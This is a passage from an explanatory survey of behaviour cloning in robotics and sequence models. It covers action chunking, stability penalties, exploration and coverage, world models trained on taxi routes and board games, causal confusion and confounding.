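This is 1.1 for ℓ = 1, as before, 1.03 for ℓ = 2, 0.90 for ℓ = 3, and 0.21 for ℓ = 10. The overreaction that ruined the learner's run is harmless if the learner executes at least three actions at a time. Within a chunk, the learner does not react to the excess it has just caused, so the excess shrinks because the system itself is stable.

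Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues generalises this. It has three conditions:

- The real system is open-loop stable.
- The policy's action changes by at most L times the change in the state.
- Each chunk is the sequence of actions that the policy would produce in some simulated system that it stabilises.

The simulated system need not resemble the real one. In the example, the learner's chunk is what the rule u = 0.6x would produce in a system whose next state is 0.2x + u. If the executed chunks are long enough, then

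trajectory error ≤ constant × error on the demonstrator's runs

The trajectory error is the sum of squared distances between the learner's run and the demonstrator's, in both states and actions, with each step capped at 1. The other error is the sum of squared differences in action on the demonstrator's runs. The constant depends on C, ρ and L but not on T.

The proof compares two runs of the chunked policy over one chunk. The gap between them at the end is at most (1 + L) × C² × ℓ × ρ^(ℓ−1) times the gap at the start. This factor falls below 1 when the chunk length ℓ is large enough, because ρ^(ℓ−1) shrinks faster than ℓ grows. The required length grows only logarithmically with C and L. In the example, this conservative bound guarantees that the gap shrinks once ℓ reaches 16, although three steps are enough.

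Chunking avoids the exponential lower bound for stable systems because most actions depend on an earlier state instead of the current one. A learner that predicts a long chunk but executes only its first action doesn't get this protection. Chunking also doesn't help if the system is unstable. If the next state is 1.2x + u, an error in the first of ten actions grows about fivefold before the robot observes its state again. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without low-level controllers to stabilise it. For unstable systems they recommend noise injection, which changes the data rather than the policy.

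### The tool-hang experiment

Zhang and colleagues first tested chunking on a six-dimensional version of the hard stable system. They trained learners on 100 runs of 64 steps, with chunk lengths from 1 to 16. Every learner fitted the training data with an error of at most one in a million, but errors still grew exponentially for the learner that observed the state at every step. Longer chunks reduced these errors.

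The researchers then tested tool-hang, a task from the robomimic benchmark in which a simulated robot arm assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. Human demonstrators often pause or rely on memory, which could give chunking other advantages. To rule these out, the researchers first trained a policy on human data, then used it as the demonstrator with its randomness switched off. This policy received the full state and gave position commands, which low-level controllers tracked.

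The learners had the same architecture as the demonstrator, except that they predicted between 4 and 32 actions at once. The researchers trained them on 50 or 100 successful runs and varied how many of the predicted actions the learners executed. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. Predicting more actions without executing them helped much less. Very long chunks lowered success again, as expected, because a learner executing 32 actions goes about a second and a half without a new observation. The training did not force the learners to satisfy the theorem's condition about a simulated system, so the benefit seems to extend beyond the cases the proof covers.

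### Stability or memory?

A person operating a robot may pause before closing the gripper. The last two camera frames don't show how long the robot has been waiting, so a policy that receives only those frames may wait again each time it selects an action. Executing a chunk of actions longer than the pause removes this problem. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that this is the main reason long chunks help. They call a demonstrator Markovian if it chooses actions from the current state alone, and non-Markovian if it also relies on the past.

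They trained diffusion policies to predict 15 actions from two frames, then varied the number executed before the next look from 1 to 15. Plotting success against this number gives what they call a success-horizon curve. (The horizon here is the number of actions executed at a time, not T.) Their main task was to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top in simulation. They compared three demonstrators, with 200 runs from each:

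- A person controlled the robot remotely.
- A scripted controller chose its actions from the current and previous states, both of which the learner could see.
- The same controller acquired hidden habits, including pauses of up to 16 steps, secret offsets to its path and repeated attempts at alignment.

With the human demonstrator, success was highest when the robot executed a medium number of actions at a time, and it fell on either side. With the plain scripted controller, executing one action at a time was best, and success fell almost steadily as the number rose. Adding the hidden habits to the controller made a medium number best again. The contrast between human and Markovian demonstrators also appeared in three other simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and doing kitchen chores. The failures fitted the explanation, since robots that looked at every step often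 hovered over the table leg or repeated an alignment without moving on to the next stage.

The researchers then tried to reduce compounding errors, to see whether short chunks would then perform as well as long ones. With only 100 runs from the Markovian demonstrator, executing four actions at a time was best, so compounding errors did matter there. Between 200 and 1,000 runs, extra data shifted the curve only slightly towards shorter execution. They also ran three rounds of 40 corrections each, in which a person marked where a failed run had gone wrong and the demonstrator took over from that point. The curve shifted slightly for the Markovian demonstrator and not noticeably for the one with hidden habits, whose corrections contained the same habits.

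In an appendix, the researchers tested noise injection by disturbing the scripted controller's movements but recording its actions without the noise. They used the version with hidden habits, tried five noise levels and left between 60% and 90% of the runs undisturbed. Moderate settings raised success both for single actions and for chunks of eight or more, but did not clearly favour shorter execution.

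Zeng and colleagues do not consider this a clean test, because it was biased in both directions. Noise could push the robot back into an earlier stage of the task while the controller carried on with the next one, so similar states received different labels, which favours long chunks. But the later actions in a recorded chunk were responses to noise that the learner could not foresee, which favours short chunks.

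If missing memory is the problem, giving the policy more frames should solve it. With 16 or 20 frames, policies trained on the human table-leg data did best when they executed only one or two actions at a time. Among policies trained on 1,000 runs from the controller with hidden habits, the best long-memory ones executed fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded in 93.2% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which executed six.

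The researchers also tested two tasks on real robots: tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Frames the policy sees | Pill, 2 actions per look | Pill, 8 actions per look | Paper slip, 2 actions per look | Paper slip, 8 actions per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
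| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

With so few trials, the differences between the best short-memory and long-memory results (75% against 90%, and 80% against 85%) could be due to chance. The reversal in the ranking of chunk lengths is more convincing, because it occurs in both tasks and matches the simulations.

The tool-hang result conflicts with this account, since chunking helped there even though the demonstrator was Markovian. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the learners had too little data, or that keeping only the successful runs of a demonstrator that succeeded about 70% of the time may have made the data non-Markovian. The second explanation seems unlikely for a deterministic demonstrator, because discarding its failures changes which states appear in the data but not the action it takes in any of them. The first fits well, because the tool-hang learners had at most 100 runs, and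 Zeng and colleagues also found that chunking helped with a Markovian demonstrator at that dataset size. On this evidence, chunking reduces compounding errors mainly when data are scarce, but it still helps with missing memory when datasets are larger.

Lazzati and colleagues also find that both effects play a part, but they dispute that the robot needs to act without looking. They tested delayed policies, which look at every step but choose each action from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, ordinary policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. The robot had accumulated less error when it made the older observation, so that observation is closer to the demonstrator's states. They prove the same limit on error growth for a delay or a chunk of k steps, of order (k+1)^(T/k). At T = 100 and k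 = 10 this is about 26 billion, which is far below 2^100 but still much too large to be a useful guarantee.

Delay alone did not always work as well as chunks. In the tool-hang task with human demonstrations, ordinary policies succeeded 28.0% of the time, policies with a delay 51.6%, and policies with chunks 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to averaging. A chunked policy learns to predict an action from observations of many ages, and combining these predictions partly cancels their errors. When they used the same policy with a randomly chosen delay at each step, it succeeded 71.8% of the time, nearly as often as with chunks.

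### Training for stability directly

Chunking relies on the stability of the system and makes the robot slower to react. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, instead train the policy itself to bring the robot back towards recorded behaviour. Let z be a small gap between the current state and a recorded one. Close to the recorded state, the gap changes at a rate of approximately A × z. The matrix A combines the system's response to states and actions with the policy's response to states. The gap shrinks over time if all the eigenvalues of A, which act as growth rates, have negative real parts. Training minimises the sum, over all recorded pairs, of

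squared error in the action + λ × (sum of the positive real parts of A's eigenvalues)

where λ sets the weight of the stability penalty. The equivalent penalty in the one-number example would apply to the learner's 1.1 because it exceeds 1, and would push its response from 0.6 down towards 0.5. Calculating the penalty requires knowing how the system responds to actions, which is the knowledge that the lower bounds assume the learner lacks. The method also promises stability only near the recorded states, where the linear approximation holds.

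Engineers often know how a robot's body moves but not how its surroundings will respond. For this case, Mehta and colleagues apply the eigenvalue penalty only to the robot's own part of A and add a second penalty on how strongly the robot's motion depends on the surroundings. A robot playing air hockey would be most stable if it ignored the puck, so the weights on the penalties have to balance stability against doing the task.

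They tested this version on a real robot arm playing a simplified game of air hockey. Ten people each controlled the arm for about two and a half minutes, and the researchers trained separate policies on 15, 60 or 120 seconds of each person's data. With all three amounts, policies with the stability penalties moved more smoothly and hit the puck more times in a row than plain behaviour cloning. When they pooled 20 minutes of data from all ten people, the two methods scored about equally, so here too the benefit was greatest when data were scarce.

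## Which states greedy and epsilon-greedy data contain

A greedy demonstrator needs to recover only when randomness in the environment pushes it off its usual path, while an epsilon-greedy one also strays through its own random actions. The number of recoveries in the epsilon-greedy recordings, and how far from the path they begin, depend on the exploration rate ε and the number of available actions, A.

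### Coverage and the density ratio

The density ratio measures coverage one state at a time. It compares how often the learner L and the demonstrator D visit a state s:

w(s) = d_L(s) / d_D(s)

A ratio of 40 means that the learner visits the state 40 times as often as the demonstrator did. If the learner reaches a state that the demonstrator never reached, the ratio is infinite. Let C be the largest ratio over all states. The learner's error rate on its own states, η_L, weights the error in each state by d_L(s), which equals w(s) × d_D(s). Therefore

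η_L ≤ C × η

An error here is an action that differs from the demonstrator's best-rated action, because the learner should copy the demonstrator's greedy policy, not its random actions. By the recoverability bound, the learner's cost exceeds that greedy policy's by at most μ × T × C × η.

C is a worst-case measure, so a single state with a high ratio makes it large, even if the learner rarely visits that state. A small C therefore rules out serious damage from the mismatch, but the mismatch may do no damage even when C is large.

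Reinforcement learning theorists often use "coverage" differently, to mean how well the data cover the states a good policy visits. A good demonstrator's own recordings have the best possible coverage in this sense, but *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* points out that such coverage is not enough to prevent compounding errors in continuous control.

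### Why long detours stay rare

The environment's part in the probability of a run is the same for both policies, so it cancels when we divide the learner's probability by the demonstrator's. Each step then contributes the learner's probability for the action, which is at most 1, divided by the demonstrator's. This gives a factor of

- at most 1/(1 − ε + ε/A) if the learner takes the best-rated action
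- at most A/ε if it takes any other action

At ε = 0.1 with four actions, these limits are 1.08 and 40. A path that deviates from the greedy choice k times can therefore raise the ratio by a factor of (A/ε)^k, which is 40 for one deviation, 1,600 for two and 64,000 for three.

The factors of 1.08 also multiply, to about 2,400 over 100 steps, but this mostly reflects how unlikely any exact run is. Many different runs can lead to the same state, and if a demonstrator returns to its usual path, its earlier random actions soon stop affecting which states it visits. The factor of 40 per deviation matters more because some states can only be reached through several deviations close together.

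Long detours are therefore rare at any small ε. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the factor for three deviations from 64,000 to 512,000. The factor also grows with the number of available actions. In a game with 30 legal moves and ε = 0.1, it is 27 million for three deviations.

An epsilon-greedy policy has trouble getting far from the greedy path because it draws each random action independently, and the greedy actions in between tend to undo the detour. A policy that directs its exploration can get further. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) compares random actions with its own method, which heads for under-explored states. From the same starting position, the directed policy was more likely to reach distant states.

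### The corridor at different exploration rates

The corridor demonstrator steps right on the middle row and back towards that row anywhere else. At ε = 0.1, it leaves the middle row with probability 5% per step, half of it upwards and half downwards. From any other row it moves one row closer with probability 92.5% and one row further out with probability 2.5%. In the long run, moves outwards and inwards between neighbouring rows must balance:

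5% × share of steps on the middle row = 92.5% × share one row off

2.5% × share one row off = 92.5% × share two rows off

The same equation holds for each row further out, so each row is 37 times rarer than the one before it. In 1,000 runs, or 100,000 recorded states, about 5,100 states are one row off the middle, 140 are two rows off and 4 are three rows off. The greedy demonstrator's data contain none of these states.

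The 5,100 states are enough to distinguish the two learners, which was not possible with greedy data. The learner that steps right everywhere now differs from the demonstrator's rule in about 5% of recorded states, while the one that has learned to step back still has no errors.

Epsilon-greedy data also covers a learner that strays by one row well. The learner that slipped upwards with probability 0.001 and never returned spent 4.9% of its steps one row above the middle. The epsilon-greedy demonstrator spends about 2.6% of its steps there, so the density ratio is only 1.9. But collecting 100 examples from three rows away would take about 27,000 runs.

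A higher exploration rate gives more of these examples but makes the runs worse. The table shows long-run averages, and its first three columns are counts per 100,000 recorded states.

| ε | One row off | Two rows off | Three rows off | Cells gained per 100 steps | Steps off the middle row per 100 | Actions that are not the best-rated one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
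| 0.01 | 500 | 1 | 0.003 | 99 | 0.5 | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 5,100 | 140 | 4 | 85 | 5 | 7.5% |
| 0.3 | 15,900 | 1,500 | 150 | 58 | 18 | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 26,700 | 5,300 | 1,100 | 33 | 33 | 37.5% |

Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 yields nearly 300 times as many examples from three rows off, but the walker advances only a third as fast as the greedy one. In the version of the corridor with a cliff on either side, even a walker with ε = 0.1 would fall in more than 99% of runs, and most of the data would come from the bottom of the cliff.

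*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves a related trade-off for a cloned policy that mixes in uniformly random actions to try everything the demonstrator might do. In the worst case, the share of random actions can be at most proportional to the accepted loss in performance. The guaranteed coverage of the demonstrator's actions is smaller than that share by a factor of A, the number of available actions.

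Scripted robot controllers have the same problem as greedy demonstrators. In *ExpertGen* (2026), policies trained on scripted demonstrations had low success rates for some starting positions of the object because the scripts covered too few states. Adding noise to the horizontal position widened coverage and partly solved the problem.

### Executed and intended actions

Coverage alone is not enough, as Gao and colleagues note, because demonstrations can also contain errors. An epsilon-greedy demonstrator makes errors by design, because its intended action is always the one it rates best but its executed action is sometimes random. If the executed actions are recorded as labels, then at ε = 0.1 with four actions, 7.5% of the labels are random errors. Human demonstrators' slips also end up in the data, and *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) warns that standard behaviour cloning then trains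 the robot to imitate them.

A learner trained with the logarithmic loss on plenty of data will reproduce the demonstrator's action probabilities. If it samples its actions from them, it will also reproduce the demonstrator's random errors, but always taking the most likely action removes those errors. On the middle row of the corridor, with tens of thousands of examples, this works almost perfectly.

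It works less well in rarely visited states, which exploration was supposed to cover. The four examples from three rows off probably come from four different cells. A learner that treats each cell separately has only one label for each, and that label is wrong 7.5% of the time. With three labels per cell, choosing the most common one reduces the risk of error to about 1.3%. All cells on one side of the middle call for the same action, so a learner can also pool their examples, but this depends on how well it generalises.

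Continuous actions cause a different problem, because a learner trained with squared error predicts an average. Suppose a car's steering angle ranges from −30 to 30 degrees and the demonstrator picks a uniformly random angle on 10% of steps. Where the best angle is 20 degrees, the recorded angles average 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 degrees. The learner will understeer on every bend, and more data will not fix this. Noise centred on the intended angle does not cause this bias, but the learner needs enough examples for the noise to average out.

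In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) tested the harm from noisy labels separately from the benefit of wider coverage. In one task a point had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and in another a simulated robot arm had to place a square nut on a peg. The researchers added centred noise either to the scripted demonstrator's actions, which also made the labels noisy, or to the system's response, which left the labels clean. They matched the amounts of noise so that both methods produced the same distribution of states.

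With 1,000 recorded runs of the first task or 200 of the second, noisy labels were moderately worse than clean ones, and some action noise worked better than none. With 10 or 50 runs, noisy labels were much worse. Wider coverage did not always help, even with clean labels. In the nut task, success fell once the noise spread the data too thinly.

Noise injection keeps the labels clean by recording the action the demonstrator intended. A program that learns from rewards does not need clean labels, because the rewards show which actions work. In a small problem in *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), such a program eventually learned the best policy at ε = 0.05, at ε = 0.3 and even at ε = 1, where every action is random.

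### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by the turns of the route as compass directions. The models learned to predict the next turn. The routes were of three kinds:

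- Shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides.
- Noisy shortest paths, for which the researchers made 50 versions of the map by adding a random delay to every street, then found the shortest paths on each.
- Random walks, which took a random street at every intersection.

To test the models on unfamiliar states, the researchers gave them new origin-destination pairs and sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one. Random detours used a random legal turn, and adversarial detours used the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The destination always remained reachable. The table shows the fraction of valid routes for different probabilities of a detour at each turn.

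| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
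| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Shortest-path sequences average about 38 turns, so at 1%, roughly a third of routes of that length would contain a detour. Failures rose by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

The noisy data did not help because the noise was in the map rather than in the driving. Every noisy route is still the best route on some version of the Manhattan map. It may differ from the ordinary shortest path, but it never contains a wrong turn followed by a recovery, so the noisy routes added variety without covering the states that follow a mistake. An epsilon-greedy driver would have made wrong turns and recovered from them.

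The shortest-path data does not cover those states, even if it includes another ride to the same destination that started from the intersection where the detour ended. A transformer's input is the whole route so far, and the data does not contain the sequence of turns that led to that intersection.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the shortest-path model, which had 89 million parameters and 120 million training tokens, while the other two models had 1.5 billion parameters each. The noisy-path model trained five times on 1.7 billion tokens, and the random-walk model trained once on 4.7 billion. Since the noisy-path model had as many parameters and processed more tokens in total, scale alone is unlikely to explain the gap between these two models, although the random walks included about three times as many distinct routes.

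Random walks are also poor demonstrations of how to reach a destination quickly. The shortest-path model found the shortest path 97% of the time when there were no detours. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) observed in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk model wanders and often overshoots its destination before looping back. The validity scores do not count this wandering as a failure.

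Beckmann and colleagues also looked inside the models for a representation of the taxi's current position. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the random-walk model, compared with 12.7% in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy-path model.

Even the random-walk model had gaps in its coverage. It made an illegal move on 8.5% of trips that were longer than usual for its training data. Its internal signal for the correct position weakened sharply when it had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal. These states made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test distribution. Detours caused failures mainly by pushing the taxi into these states, rather than through the individual wrong turns. Strengthening the position signal raised the model's success rate in a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%.

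A smaller experiment suggests that the advantage of exploratory data does not come only from its quantity. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small transformers on a million examples each from 4×4 grids. One model learned to predict the next step of random walks and was 98.3% accurate on larger, 5×5 grids. Another learned to find shortest paths after seeing a tidy tour of all 16 cells. It was perfect on that task but solved only 3.6% of paths from one edge of a 5×5 grid to the other. After further training with random walks instead of tidy tours, it solved 78% of them. This improvement is more informative than the difference between the two models, which were trained on different tasks.

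### Random games and expert games

The results for board games are more mixed. Vafa and colleagues repeated the detour test with two models of Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. With 1% random detours, the championship model completed 66% of games legally and the synthetic model completed 99%. With 10% random detours, the figures were 5% and 97%.

In chess, however, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that models trained on expert or human games often looked more reliable than those trained on random games. They had each model play against opponents that made only legal moves and counted the games in which the model made an illegal one. Against an opponent that moved at random, a model trained on 16 million human games failed in 10.7% of games, compared with 67.3% for a model trained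 on 10 million random games.

Those games began with ten moves taken from the model's own training data. When the researchers replaced them with 60 random moves, the human-trained model's failure rate rose from 10.7% to 49.5%. Against an opponent that tried to make the model play illegal moves, the rate rose from about 39% to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had seemed reliable because its own moves kept returning games to familiar positions. It had learned to predict good moves, which concentrates its predictions on a few options, but it had not fully learned the rules.

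But random games did not produce a reliable model either. Chess has so many possible positions that even ten million random games cover only a tiny fraction of them, so a model trained on random games still has to generalise. Models can sometimes generalise well without such data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, report that a chess transformer with 270 million parameters consistently chose legal moves in positions very different from its training data. When the training data covers a state poorly, it does not determine what the learner will do there, but the learner may still act correctly.

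### The tandem experiments

Unlike these game and navigation studies, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the exploration rate of an otherwise fixed demonstrator. They used a "tandem" setup, which pairs an active and a passive agent on Atari games. The active agent played epsilon-greedily and learned from its own games. The passive agent had the same network design but different starting weights, and it trained on the same data in the same order without ever choosing an action.

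Both agents learned to estimate the future reward of each action, so this was not behaviour cloning. The passive agent generally played much worse than the active one, and this held across a set of 57 games. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents' greedy choices differed in more than 75% of the recorded states on average. Their estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less so for the others. If the passive agent slightly overrates an action that rarely appears in the data, it will take that action and drift into unfamiliar states. The active agent would try the action, get a poor result and correct its estimate.

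Raising the active agent's ε substantially improved the passive agent's score relative to the active one's, and lowering ε reduced it. Part of this comparison is hard to interpret because a higher ε also hurt the active agent in games that require precise control. The researchers therefore stopped training the active agent and changed only the ε it used to generate data. A higher ε again helped the passive agent considerably.

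The researchers also tested randomness in the environment, using "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. This had no substantial effect on the gap, as expected, because it does not add new kinds of action to the data.

In one experiment, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained active agent, then kept learning from games played by the original, which no longer changed. Although the data came from the passive agent's own initial policy, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. Even unlimited data from one epsilon-greedy policy contained too little information about the actions that policy seldom took.

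Ostrovski and colleagues also tested several other explanations:

- The passive agent normally updates its estimates partly from its own earlier estimates, which can amplify errors. Using the active agent's estimates instead closed only a small part of the gap.
- Letting the passive agent learn from a larger store of past games slowed its decline but mostly did not prevent it.
- More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it had not simply trained too little.
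- When it could train only the last layer of its network and shared the rest with the active agent, it performed about equally well. This suggests that the full network's freedom to generalise wrongly was part of the problem.

The variant closest to imitation trained the passive agent to match the active agent's ratings of every action in the recorded states. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games. The ratings cover actions that the active agent did not take, but only in states that it visited, which may be why some of the gap remained.

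The researchers also let the passive agent play some games itself and mixed them into its training data. The gap shrank substantially when these games made up 10–20% of the data and disappeared when they made up half.

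## Telling state mismatch from other causes of failure

The passive Atari agents did badly partly because their data covered some actions thinly and partly because their networks generalised wrongly. Failures often have mixed causes like this. When a learner scores well on recorded data and then fails in use, there are four main suspects:

- **Uncovered states.** The learner's actions lead to states that the recordings do not contain.
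- **A misleading cue.** The learner relies on an input that usually accompanies the demonstrator's actions but does not cause them.
- **Hidden information.** The demonstrator acted on something that the learner cannot observe.
- **A weak model class.** None of the policies that training can choose from copies the demonstrator well enough.

The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, recording more recoveries helps when the learner reaches states that the demonstrations don't cover, but not when it never receives the information it needs.

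### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two learners that drive a car from camera images. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, so it never starts braking. This is causal confusion: the learner has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause. A telltale sign is that extra information makes the learner worse.

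De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the problem by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the learner's input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. All the learners had almost no error on held-out recordings. The rewards of learners without the extra input approached the demonstrator's as the number of recordings grew, while learners with it needed many more recordings or never caught up. In Pong, the learner that saw the previous action had a lower held-out loss but earned a lower reward.

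This setup is artificial, but de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in the video game GTA V. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved predictions on held-out data, but the car drove about half as far and its average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5.

To fix this, they searched for the inputs that influence the demonstrator's actions. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs masked, so that it could act on any subset. They then compared subsets, either by the reward the network earned with each in trial runs or by asking the demonstrator what to do in states where the subsets led to different actions. In the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the right inputs. Asking the demonstrator also worked there, but not in the Atari games.

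### Repeating the last action

The most common misleading cue may be the demonstrator's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at a red light. The demonstrator brakes for many steps and then accelerates. A learner that always repeats the demonstrator's previous action is wrong only once in the recording, when the light turns green, but if it drove the car itself, it would never set off. The previous action need not be an input, because the learner can often infer it from two successive images.

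Wen and colleagues trained learners on six simulated robots, using joint positions from the last two frames. To detect copying, they trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The learner's actions were more predictable than the demonstrator's on all six robots. For Walker2d, the squared prediction error was 0.005 for the learner and 0.025 for the demonstrator. One Walker2d learner fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some HalfCheetah learners never started moving.

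To discourage copying, Wen and colleagues trained the policy against a second network that predicted the previous action from the policy's internal features. They also gave this second network the current action, so that the policy had to discard only past information irrelevant to its current choice. This training, combined with a general limit on how much information the features could carry, raised the reward from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d and from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper. The demonstrators' rewards were 2,428 and 1,780, respectively. A version without the general limit had about ten times the squared error of ordinary cloning on held-out Hopper recordings, but more than twice the reward.

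Removing the earlier frame also prevents copying, but a single frame of joint positions does not show how fast the joints are moving. Walker2d learners given one frame scored only 363. A policy may also rely on cues other than the previous action. *BPP* (2026), a paper on robot policies with long memories, warns that long input histories contain other irrelevant patterns that a policy can learn to use.

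### Is this just covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues argue that these failures are covariate shift driven by feedback, and that describing them in causal terms is confusing. A confounder influences two quantities and so makes them correlated. De Haan and colleagues identify the previous state and action as the confounder, but both are in the recordings, so a learner can account for them. If the learner observes everything relevant and has unlimited data from every situation, behaviour cloning finds the right rule. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to limited data or a weak model class.

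Suppose a pedestrian is on the road for 10 consecutive steps in every 100. The demonstrator brakes during those steps, and the brake light shows whether the car braked on the previous step. A learner that brakes whenever the light is on disagrees with the demonstrator twice per 100 steps, once when the pedestrian appears and once just after the pedestrian has gone, so its imitation error is 2%. When the learner drives, the light never comes on, so it misses all 10 braking steps.

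A learner that brakes for the pedestrian has no error, so behaviour cloning should prefer it given enough data. But if its network misjudges whether a pedestrian is there in 5% of images, following the light gives lower error on the recordings. The recordings do include the crucial situation, a pedestrian ahead with the light off, but it makes up 1% of the demonstrator's steps and 10% of the light-follower's, a density ratio of 10.

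Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes by whether the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and whether the density ratio has a finite limit C.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the demonstrator? | Do the recordings cover the learner's states? | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Enough recordings and a broad policy class |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, with a density ratio of at most C | Recordings and a simulator |
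| Hard | No | No | A demonstrator who can label the learner's own states |

In the Goldilocks regime, the earlier limits of μTCη and T²η on the extra cost both apply to behaviour cloning. To reduce this cost without asking the demonstrator for more labels, they propose a family of algorithms called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). The simplest version repeats three steps:

1. Run the current learner in a simulator to find out which states it reaches.
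2. Estimate the density ratio for each recorded state and multiply the loss there by this estimate.
3. Add the weighted losses to those from earlier rounds and retrain the learner.

In the pedestrian example, weighting by the light-follower's density ratios raises the light-follower's error from 2% to 10%, while the pedestrian-follower's error stays at 5%. Training now selects the pedestrian-follower without any new labels.

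For a variant that trains a separate policy for each time step, Spencer and colleagues prove that

J(L) − J(D) ≤ μ × T × (η_w + γ)

where η_w is the learner's weighted error and γ measures the error in the estimated density ratios. The T² has gone, but η_w can be much larger than η if the model class is weak. Another version of ALICE compares the states that follow each action instead of the actions themselves. It requires the learner to be able to get back to the demonstrator's distribution in a single step, which Spencer and colleagues admit is often a very strong condition.

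Their experiments support the diagnosis more than the remedy. On seven standard control tasks, behaviour cloning from 25 recorded runs came close to the demonstrator in nearly every case, with a reward of 5,349 against 5,496 in Walker2d, so these tasks could not show that ALICE does better. They also report reasonable results from repeating experiments by de Haan and colleagues, using stronger optimisation and different model classes.

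The dispute over the cause is largely about words, since both groups describe a learner that relies on an input which predicts well on the demonstrator's states and badly on its own. Spencer and colleagues agree that a confounder missing from the data would cause failure even with unlimited recordings. But the two groups' remedies differ. Dropping an input requires trial runs or further questions to the demonstrator, and it does harm if the input is useful, as past actions often are for smooth control. ALICE keeps every input but needs a simulator and adequate coverage, because no weighting could help if the recordings never showed the demonstrator starting to brake.

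### Information that only the demonstrator had

Suppose instead that the demonstrator can see the pedestrian but the learner's camera cannot. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats this kind of problem and the brake-light problem as special cases of one framework. In practice they differ, because the learner cannot detect a pedestrian who is missing from its input, however much data it trains on.

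*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the consequences with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The recordings show which box it opened and what was inside, but not what it knew. A model trained on them correctly predicts that the demonstrator opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model then chooses a box itself, it picks at random but still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The model makes this error because it treats its own action as evidence about the world, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

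The error has a simple form. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. A model that learns from the demonstrator's behaviour updates its belief as

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is appropriate when the demonstrator chose a, because the demonstrator knew θ, but it should be left out when the model chose a without knowing θ.

In a second example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than some other machine, by three. But the model also mistakenly counts its own choice as evidence, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the odds double after a loss. The model settled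 on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 plays. When Ortega and colleagues left out this factor, all three runs settled on the best machine.

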